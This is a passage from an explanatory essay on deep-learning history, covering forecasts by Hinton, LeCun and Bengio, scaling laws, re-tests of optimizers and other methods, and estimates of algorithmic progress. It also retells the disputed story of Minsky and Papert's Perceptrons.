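aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), and output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

If the scores for two words are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Because the weights vary smoothly with q, backpropagation can train the network. The vision systems needed reinforcement learning because they made an all-or-nothing choice, looking at one patch of a picture and ignoring the rest. Reinforcement learning is slow because each reward carries very little information.

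Bengio had co-written the 2014 paper that introduced attention for translation, so this forecast extended a result less than a year old. The forecast was correct as worded for about two years, and Google moved its translation service to recurrent networks with attention in late 2016. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer, which keeps attention but drops the recurrent network. Nearly all leading language models since then have been transformers.

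The reasoning forecast is the hardest to score. LeCun and colleagues wrote that operations on large vectors would have to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols. Networks with an added memory had recently learned to sort a list, and to say where Frodo was after reading a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*. Today's reasoning models do compute with vectors, but they also write out their steps in words, and many can run ordinary programs to check their work. A supporter of symbolic AI could reasonably claim some of the credit. A forecast that AI would "ultimately" need complex reasoning was also almost certain to come true.

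The five forecasts describe new designs, and none mentions size. The review's introduction does say that deep learning would soon have many more successes because it needs little engineering by hand and can easily take advantage of more data and computing power.

### Capsules and other next steps

In February 2020 the same three researchers spoke at an AI conference in New York, and each recommended a different method. According to *Meeting of the Minds*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Hinton presented capsules, LeCun presented energy-based models, and Bengio presented a "consciousness prior".

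Hinton complained that convolutional networks have trouble with three-dimensional objects, which look different from every angle. In 2017 he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst had proposed a remedy, the capsule network. A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length represents how likely it is that a part, such as a nose, is present, and its direction represents properties such as the part's position and angle. Each capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to predict the vector of a larger object that the part might belong to. The network sends more of the nose and mouth capsules' output to the capsule for a face if their predictions for that face agree, and less if they disagree.

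The 2017 network had an error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits. But on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined had an error rate of 10.6%, compared with about 3% for the best conventional networks. In 2019 Felix Michels and colleagues reported that capsule networks were as easy to fool with adversarial examples as convolutional ones. In 2021 Bengio and colleagues still expected networks of this general kind to be far less vulnerable to such examples. Researchers still publish capsule networks for specialised tasks such as medical imaging, but as far as outsiders know, no leading language or image model uses them.

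Capsules may never have had a fair test. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued in 2019 that chips and software were so closely tuned to standard networks that capsules ran very inefficiently. Bengio and colleagues also point out that attention, like capsules, treats a group of units as a single vector. But that resemblance is loose, and almost any proposal would count as a success by such a standard.

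LeCun's bet on energy-based models is unresolved. These models are trained to give a low number to two things that fit together, such as a video clip and a plausible next frame, and a high number to two things that don't. LeCun hoped this would do for images and video what guessing words had done for text. A related method has been very useful for still images. OpenAI's CLIP learned in 2021 to match pictures with captions, and OpenAI built DALL-E 2 on it. Progress in learning about the world from video has been slower, and LeCun's start-up is still working on it.

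Bengio wanted networks to do the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call system 2. He proposed that they use a small set of high-level variables, so that one bit instead of many pixels would represent, for example, whether a person is wearing glasses. He correctly identified deliberate thinking as an obstacle, but machines became much better at it after 2024 through a different method, reinforcement learning on steps written out in words.

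François Chollet underestimated the simpler approach of generating source code directly. In *The future of deep learning*, a 2017 post on the blog of his software library Keras, he correctly predicted that researchers would combine deep learning with programs that write programs. But he thought machines would generate neural networks with added programming elements such as loops, and that this would be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code". Language models now routinely write ordinary source code, and the hybrid he described has remained a minor line of research.

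### What they thought was still missing

In *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), an MIT Technology Review interview, Hinton said that deep learning would be able to do everything, but that this would take "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" as well as a massive increase in scale. He gave the transformer as an example of a past breakthrough and thought that the field particularly needed breakthroughs in getting large vectors to implement reasoning.

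Bengio and colleagues took a similar position in 2021, writing that scaling would improve existing systems a lot but could not by itself fix some fundamental deficiencies. They said networks needed far more labelled examples or trials than people, performed poorly when conditions changed, and were only beginning to handle tasks that require deliberate steps. As possible remedies, they discussed capsules, "fast weights" that change quickly and then fade to give a network a short-term memory, and networks that guide a search through possible steps, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.

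Their list of deficiencies has held up better than their list of remedies. Scaling reduced the need for examples more than they expected, since large language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in their context. It also helped with tasks that require deliberate steps. In January 2022, six months after the lecture appeared, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that very large models solved many more mathematics problems when prompted with worked examples that wrote out the steps, while smaller models gained little or nothing.

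The larger gains in reasoning came later, from reinforcement learning. Whether reinforcement learning counts as one of Hinton's conceptual breakthroughs depends on how new a method has to be. The training rule belongs to a family called policy gradients, which dates from the early 1990s, and the 2014 vision system used the same family to learn where to look. LeCun and colleagues therefore already knew of this kind of method in 2015 and expected a lot from it, but in vision.

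### Who foresaw ImageNet and scaling?

Nobody seems to have publicly predicted the ImageNet result of 2012. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits three people who each foresaw a part of it. Fei-Fei Li began collecting labelled photographs at Princeton in 2007, although a mentor told her she had taken the idea much too far. She expected more data to help but was hardly thinking about neural networks, which she and most of her colleagues considered outdated. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced software in 2006 that let scientists use graphics processors for their own calculations. He had tasks like weather simulation and oil exploration in mind.

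Hinton came closest to predicting the methods that worked. After a successful speech experiment in 2009, he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards. But he had believed in neural networks since the 1970s, so his confidence gave little indication of when they would succeed. Much of this account also comes from later memoirs and interviews. At the time, the evidence looked poor. An older method, the support vector machine, won Li's contest in 2010 and 2011, and the gains were so small that she began to wonder whether her critics were right.

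Predictions about scaling are better documented. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in their 2012 paper that faster graphics processors and bigger datasets should be enough to improve their results. They were right, although their forecast was about image recognition.

LeCun was more doubtful about how far computing power would take the field. In slides for a public lecture in Paris, LeCun (2016) wrote that "compute power is not the whole story". He guessed that computers were about a million times less powerful than the human brain. Closing that gap would take 30 years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and he warned that the improvement might not last that long. His calculation counted only better chips, but companies also buy more of them. At the growth rate that Aschenbrenner estimates, which includes both, the computing power used for training rises a millionfold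 in about 12 years.

Amodei's 2017 document on the "big blob of compute" would be a more impressive forecast, since it predates the first GPT model. But outsiders know it mainly from his later descriptions, so they can't check its original wording or whether he also wrote private forecasts that failed. Some public evidence supports him. In May 2018, he and Danny Hernandez published an analysis for OpenAI showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three to four months since 2012. They argued that people should prepare for systems far more capable than those that existed then.

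The clearest forecasts came from measurements. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu showed that error falls along a predictable curve as the amount of training data grows. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI published such curves for language models. When data and training time are not the limit, the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, depends on the number of weights N roughly as

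L ∝ N^(−0.076).

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported that a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower. The largest models in the paper had about 1.5 billion weights. Four months after the paper appeared, OpenAI published GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and broadly continued the trend.

Kaplan and his co-authors had publicly predicted which change would help and by roughly how much. They had an advantage over outside forecasters because they worked at the company building the larger model. Their curve predicts only a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. They left open how much a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and that improvement turned out to be the bigger surprise.

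### Testing foresight directly

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well researchers could predict which of two methods would work better. Each question described two methods with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which one did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The answers came from published papers. The team recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics in language research, and gave them 45 questions in all. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Majority votes among the five researchers on each topic were right on 22 of the 45 questions, or 48.9%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

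Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods and let it look up papers from before June 2024. Every test pair included at least one method published after that date. The system got 29 of the 45 questions right, or 64.4%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it scored 77%.

The experts' result is weak evidence that researchers have no foresight. With only 45 questions, someone who guesses will get between 16 and 29 right about 95% of the time, so a score of 22 is also compatible with a modest ability to predict. Wen and colleagues describe these questions as a challenging subset. Counting only the best-scoring expert on each topic gives 60%, but those experts were picked after their scores were known. Still, the votes suggest that the experts were mostly unsure. On average they agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing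 coins.

The scoring was stricter for the models. A model had to pick the same method again when the two descriptions swapped places, so random guessing would score only 25%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used the same strict scoring on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. After training on about 10,000 such pairs, a small open model scored 77.1%, and GPT-5, without that training, scored 61.1%. They tested no human experts. Their main test is also a limited measure of foresight because they split the methods from each period between training and testing, so the model could learn from results of the same years as those it had to predict. On pairs from outside language research, with results published in 2024 or later, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

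*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models choose experiments, which is closer to a researcher's daily work. In eight tasks, such as choosing data for pre-training, a person or a model proposed one experiment after another. A separate coding model ran each experiment and reported the result, up to a limit of 40 hours on one chip. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by one of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

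Participants in TasteVal see each result before they choose the next experiment, so someone with poor foresight can make up for it by adjusting quickly. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments in advance. The best models' error was about halfway between that of the simplest approach, repeating the previous score, and the minimum that random variation allows.

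*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found similarly partial success. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. However, Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and a model may be able to recognise such changes. Predicting the size of the effect was harder. The model's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results and systematically underestimated large effects.

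Experience with a problem seems to improve predictions a good deal. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that models ranked new experiments better when they could draw on records of earlier ones in the same setting. In the natural sciences, experts also seem to know which outcomes they can predict. According to *SciPredict* (2026), they correctly predicted only about 20% of experimental outcomes overall, but 80% of those they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered impossible to predict.

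These tests cover methods or experiments that somebody can already describe, whereas the forecasters of 2015 had to guess at methods that nobody had designed yet. TasteVal comes closest to the forecasters' task, because its participants propose their own ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by novelty, and it found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the human experts' submissions. Most of these submissions combined known methods, and 8% modified one. By that standard, the transformer might count only as a modification, since attention and residual connections both existed before 2017.

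## How much of the progress came from new methods?

Papers that propose a new method for neural networks usually report that it beats the older ones. When other researchers repeat the comparison under equal conditions, the advantage often shrinks and sometimes disappears. A few methods, above all the transformer, have kept a large advantage. Estimates for language models suggest that extra computing power contributed more to progress than better methods. But nobody can fully separate the two contributions, because the most important methods helped mainly by making extra computing power more useful.

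### Are new optimizers twice as fast?

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes from backpropagation into changes of the weights. Instead of simply subtracting a small multiple of each slope, most builders of large language models have used AdamW:

new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent slopes, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes weights with small slopes move about as far as weights with large ones. The last term shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and λ controls how much.

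By 2025 researchers had announced many replacements for AdamW, usually claiming that they made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast, but few companies had adopted them. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) traced much of the claimed speedup to a weak baseline. Several of the papers announcing new optimizers had run AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3, including the step size. Tuning only the step size made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimizer could therefore seem to double the speed of training just because it was compared with a badly tuned AdamW.

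For a fair comparison, the team tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally hard:

1. They held all of an optimizer's settings fixed except one, tried a range of values for that one, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through the settings repeatedly until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
2. They identified the settings whose best values change with size or data, and tuned those again for six more combinations.
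3. A full search on models with 1.2 billion weights would have cost too much, so they fitted curves to the best values found so far and used them to predict the right settings. They checked this with one full search for AdamW, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

They measured an optimizer's speed by how much data AdamW would need to reach the same final loss. If a new optimizer reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the new one is 1.3 times as fast.

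No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, transform all the slopes in a layer together as a matrix, instead of rescaling each weight's slope separately. They were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the models trained with Muon and AdamW had almost the same average score on ten benchmarks (66.98% for Muon and 67.15% for AdamW). The team also found that the ranking of optimizers often changed late in training, so researchers who compared them halfway through could pick the wrong winner.

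### The advantage that remained

Other researchers soon questioned whether Muon's advantage shrinks with size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives rules for how an optimizer's settings should change as a network gets wider. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when their settings followed these rules, but the advantage quickly vanished as networks grew when the rules were incorrect.

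Such results are fragile because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing power. Qiu and colleagues note that loss may fall only as the 0.05th power of computing power, in which case lowering it by 1% takes about 20% more computing. In one of the Stanford team's examples, changing two of AdamW's settings lowered its loss from 3.298 to 3.263, about 1%. Two slightly wrong settings can therefore create or hide an advantage as large as the one in dispute.

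In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group later reported its own remedy, which was to keep the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon was 20–30% faster than AdamW with this change, and still only about 10% faster without it.

Whether Muon beats AdamW also depends on what researchers measure. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 comparisons that gave both the same data. But each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW did better on language when the two were compared by training time. That test used small models and an unoptimised version of Muon. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in image-generation models with up to 15 billion weights. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale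 Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pre-training data, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after being adapted to particular tasks.

Muon, then, is probably a real but modest improvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, making training 1.4 times as fast is equivalent to about two and a half months of growth in computing power.

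### Progress created by the comparison

In some fields, nearly all the apparent progress disappeared when researchers re-tested the methods. One is metric learning, which trains a network to give similar lists of numbers to images of the same kind of thing, such as two photographs of one bird species. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of a standard method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many had used unrealistically low scores for the old method. Some of these scores seem to have come from a 2016 paper that tested the method using only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs. Later researchers copied the scores instead of running the old method themselves.

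Other papers changed more than the method. One widely cited paper used a newer network than its competitors did. Before any metric learning, the newer network scored 48.7% on a benchmark of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for the older one.

Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and image processing, and the same amount of automatic tuning. They then measured how often the image each method picked as most similar was of the right kind. The 2006 method came first on birds, with 68.1%. It scored 81.8% on cars, against 85.5% for the best method, and 73.1% on products, against 76.2%. The newer methods had made some progress, but had not come close to doubling accuracy.

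Most of the original papers had also used the test data to choose which version of their network to report. This inflates scores even if every version is equally good. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance typically moves each measured score by about 1 percentage point. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 71.9% on average. An equally accurate older method, run only once, will average 70%, so the new method will appear almost 2 points better. Many claimed improvements in metric learning were only a few points, and most papers gave no margin of error.

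Selective reporting has the same effect across a whole field. If 20 teams each try a useless idea and only the luckiest team publishes, readers see one advance and no failures. The next paper may then have to beat that inflated score, which encourages more searching for a lucky result.

### Simple methods against deep learning

Neural networks did worse in re-tests of recommendation systems, which suggest products or films. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) looked for every deep learning method of one common type presented at four conferences between 2015 and 2018. They found 18 and could reproduce the results of only seven. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had chosen, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat those simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

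On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone placed a user's actual choice in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The original paper did not include this comparison. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues point out that weak baselines spread when researchers compare each new neural method only with earlier neural methods. In their own tests, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods but used the published settings for the neural ones. This probably gave the simple methods little unfair advantage, since those settings were the best that the original papers reported for the same data.

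These problems are not confined to the 2010s. In October 2026, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had Claude Opus 5 write competing programs for 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from papers in leading scientific journals that had proposed new deep learning methods. Each program could run for 30 minutes on ordinary processors, without using any pre-trained network. The team scored the programs with the formula

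strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published method − trivial),

where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If the trivial rule scores 50%, the published method 90% and the new baseline 88%, the baseline's strength is 38/40, or 95%.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%, and on 12 of them the baseline matched or beat the published method. But the baselines were not always simple. Of the 157 programs that produced a usable score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Claude's instructions for most tasks also included the published method's score. These results show that many elaborate designs added little, but neural networks may still have been necessary.

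On six tasks, the baselines recovered less than half of the published method's advantage. All six involved raw inputs, such as biological sequences or atomic positions, so a program had to learn which features matter. Deep networks are often good at this, although the baselines did well on some other tasks with similar inputs.

Researchers tend to re-test fields they already suspect, so these results don't give a general failure rate. Some advances have held up well. Adversarial training, for example, remained partly effective when most other defences against adversarial examples failed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes two more cases. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-ran well-known image classifiers and found that methods from 2019 needed 44 times less computing to match the 2012 ImageNet winner. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt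 LeCun's 1989 network for handwritten digits and reduced its error rate by 60% using modern training techniques, without making the network larger.

### Estimating a halving time

Re-tests can check one method at a time but not add up the progress of a whole field. Ho and colleagues tried to do that for language models by collecting the published losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law:

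L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L and N are again the loss and the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They then assumed that each year of progress in methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed amounts. If a 2022 model had a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same N and D, they attributed the difference to better methods. They fitted the formula to all the models to estimate the average yearly rate of this progress.

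The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. So if better methods halve both the weights and the text needed every 16 months, the computing power needed halves every 8 months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The team estimated the total gain from methods between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000 times, while the computing power actually used grew about a million times. In powers of ten, methods contributed a little over four and computing power six, so computing power accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth. In a separate analysis, scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

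The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending an average rate over nine years in which methods and computing power improved together. No pair of models in the data shows a saving that large, or even one of 10,000 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho discussed another objection, from the economist Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most computing power also have the best methods, the formula may attribute their success to the wrong cause. Ho conceded that progress might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate, and called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

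### A few changes behind most of the gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most components saved less than a third of the computing, and none saved half. The tested changes since the LSTM, including the switch to the transformer, would give a 21.7-fold gain if their separate gains multiplied. Together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain, because several partly did the same job. Adding published estimates for untested changes brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

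Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. Transformers needed 7.9 times less computing than LSTMs to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

A made-up example shows how this affects the estimates. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is C^(−0.06) for an old method and C^(−0.08) for a new one, where C is computing power in some unit. To match the new method at C, the old method needs C^(4/3), which is C^(1/3) times as much. The new method is therefore 10 times as efficient at 1,000 units and 100 times as efficient at a million. If computing power grows about fourfold a year, the move from 1,000 to a million takes about five years. Even if nobody invents anything in those years, someone who compares models with the old method will see efficiency rise by about 60% a year, while someone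 who compares them with the new method will see no progress.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the table gives each gain's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
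| A better balance between weights and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second change corrected the advice Kaplan and his co-authors gave companies in 2020, which was to spend most additional computing power on larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the number of weights. Following the earlier advice wasted more computing power as models grew.

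The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the estimate extrapolates the results by about five orders of magnitude in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little research on how best to scale LSTMs. The LSTMs might have performed better with other settings, in which case the transformer's advantage would partly reflect another weak baseline. Still, other evidence suggests a large advantage. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less computing. Ho's statistical estimate was only 7-fold, with a range of 3 to 46, but it was based on the assumption that the advantage does not grow much with scale.

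In a February 2026 reply, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the halving time of 8 months is mostly an effect of this growing advantage. Byrnes guessed that changes to the learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or by roughly 30% a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model and offered the figure as an impression.

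### Better methods or better text?

Much of the progress credited to new methods in these estimates may have come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, much less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two gains.

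The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The 2025 collection came from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. One could reasonably call that filter a new method, although it does not change the network. Small models probably also benefit more from careful selection, since they cannot absorb as much text. But Patel and Han stress that many design advances matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

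The pattern is similar for costs. Karpathy's program nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests one plausible breakdown of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully.

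Ho found published estimates of the overall rate ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and offered a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, for data and methods together. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. But that estimate tracks the model that used the least computing to reach a given level, which other models may have reached already. A company can save a great deal of computing by training a small model on a larger one's answers, but only if someone has already built the larger model.

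### Dividing the credit

Among the best models, computing power appears to have mattered most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on a benchmark of difficult questions, and attributes 80–90% of the top models' performance to computing power. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the computing power used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold. The growth figure is probably too high, because it starts from Llama 2 70B, when the more powerful GPT-4 was already available. Methods and data mattered more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach the same modest score fell by a factor of 50.

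Even perfect measurements would not give a single correct way to divide the credit between new methods and added computing power. In the made-up example, a company moves from the old method with 1,000 units of computing power to the new method with a million. The old method would need 100,000 times its original computing power to match the result. If the company changes method first, the new method contributes a factor of 10 and scaling a factor of 10,000, so the method gets a fifth of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If it scales first, scaling contributes a factor of 1,000 and the method a factor of 100, so the method gets two fifths. Ho and colleagues averaged over the possible orders, which is a reasonable convention but does not show how much either change would have achieved alone.

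Computing power is also a poor measure of methods that make something possible for the first time. For example, very deep networks needed residual connections, and more computing power would not have replaced them. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a more recent case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models was worth about 10 times as much pre-training, but pre-training had barely helped on Chollet's puzzles. Even so, Beren Millidge notes in a blog post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that this kind of reinforcement learning began to work only once pre-trained models were good enough.

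Scaling and a few large changes in method therefore explain the progress of language models better than a steady stream of small inventions does. The small inventions do help, but their benefits overlap, and published papers exaggerate many of them. This supports Amodei's view that clever techniques matter little, at least for most of them, but it does not support the idea that computing power would have been enough without the transformer. Methods probably deserve more of the credit in image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in seven years.

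*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends training models with the same set of old and new methods at several scales, which would give better evidence but would be expensive. Finding new methods is expensive too. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and confirm. An idea that would transform a large model may look useless in a small one, so the discovery of some of the best methods may also have depended on bigger computers.

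## How do histories of the field select successes?

Most people learn the history of neural networks from a few paragraphs in a textbook or magazine. Accounts that short leave out nearly everything, and writers who know the outcome tend to keep the events that led to it. The best-studied example is the story that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* stopped the first wave of neural network research. Both sides of the dispute have told this story, and both versions exaggerate the book's effect.

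### The official history of the perceptron

Simplified accounts that blame Minsky and Papert's book for the decline of neural network research are still common. *The Perceptron*, an article in the university magazine IISc Connect, says their critique triggered the first "AI winter", a long slump in the field. The Open University tells its students that people often credit the book with ending the perceptron's generous funding. A course text, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, says the book "nearly killed" neural network research, but also mentions other causes.

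In a 1996 paper, Olazaran called this account the "official history". As Triple Ampersand (2020) explains, Olazaran and the sociologist Trevor Pinch distinguish two ways of talking about a scientific dispute: the "research-area mode", in which specialists argue about what a result means and when it applies, and the "official-history mode", in which people treat the result as having settled the dispute.

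*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) bases much of its case on dates. It describes how the three main American groups each stopped working on neural networks at a different point, two of them before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) came out. Widrow had turned to antennas and telephone systems by the mid-1960s. The Stanford Research Institute's money for its neural network machine, Minos, ran out in 1966. The institute's group had hired one of Minsky's students, Bertram Raphael, who taught the others LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Nils Nilsson, a member of the group, told Olazaran that this "started to be more interesting than neural networks".

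Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971. In his last years he was building Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. But the Office of Naval Research rarely paid for large projects, and he could not persuade other agencies to do so. A university colleague said that his grants had "melted like summer snow" and blamed a law that required military research money to serve a military need. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

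So a book from 1969 cannot explain most of the departures. Its arguments may have had some effect before it was published, since they were well known by the mid-1960s and Minsky had advised the Stanford Research Institute group a couple of times.

The claim about an AI winter is even weaker. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) found that some histories date the first winter to about 1973, when the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding and a critical report led the British government to withdraw support from AI at all but two universities. Those cuts hurt symbolic AI, the approach that Minsky and Papert favoured, so a critique of perceptrons can hardly have caused them. Nilsson, who later wrote a history of the field, called 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes".

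### How the verdict changed sides

Minsky and Papert offered only their intuitive judgement about networks with many layers. Block noticed the gap at once, writing in his 1970 review that perceptron researchers saw the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert treated it as "the final structure".

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon listed "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for symbolic AI. But a lack of competing hypotheses is weak evidence when the rival researchers have lost their funding. Olazaran concludes that symbolic AI's victory led people to believe that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* had discredited neural networks, and that this belief did not cause the victory.

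The revival of neural networks in the 1980s reversed the lesson drawn from Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented backpropagation as an answer to Minsky and Papert's challenge and called their pessimism "misplaced". The new account treated the book as a famous mistake that had held the field back. Both the old and new accounts depend on the same exaggeration, that Minsky and Papert declared multilayer networks hopeless.

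The technical argument was still going on. Rumelhart and his colleagues had trained a network to determine whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on. Training took 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 possible patterns, or 45,200 in all. They counted this as a success, but Minsky and Papert replied in 1988 that nobody could tell whether the result was good or bad without knowing why it took so long.

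The participants' own accounts also changed with events. In 1981, when neural networks were out of fashion, Minsky said of the thousands of papers on perceptrons that "our book put a stop to those". By 1988 networks were back in fashion, and Papert was stressing that more than half the book was findings in the perceptron's favour. In a 2011 interview, *The problem with perceptrons*, Minsky complained that a "false rumor" had convinced people that networks had escaped the limits he and Papert had proved. He was right that the theorems still held. He also said that the rumour had stopped all progress in understanding the limits of layered networks without loops, but mathematicians had been proving limits on layered circuits since the early 1980s, often using the odd-or-even task as their example.

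Olazaran's account also has weaknesses. He did his American interviews in 1989, at the height of the revival and more than twenty years after the events. He also assumes that a controversy decides which position is technically superior, so superiority cannot explain who won. This assumption makes it easy to underrate technical failure, but his own interviews show how much it mattered, because nobody in the 1960s could train several layers.

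### Why did neural networks come back?

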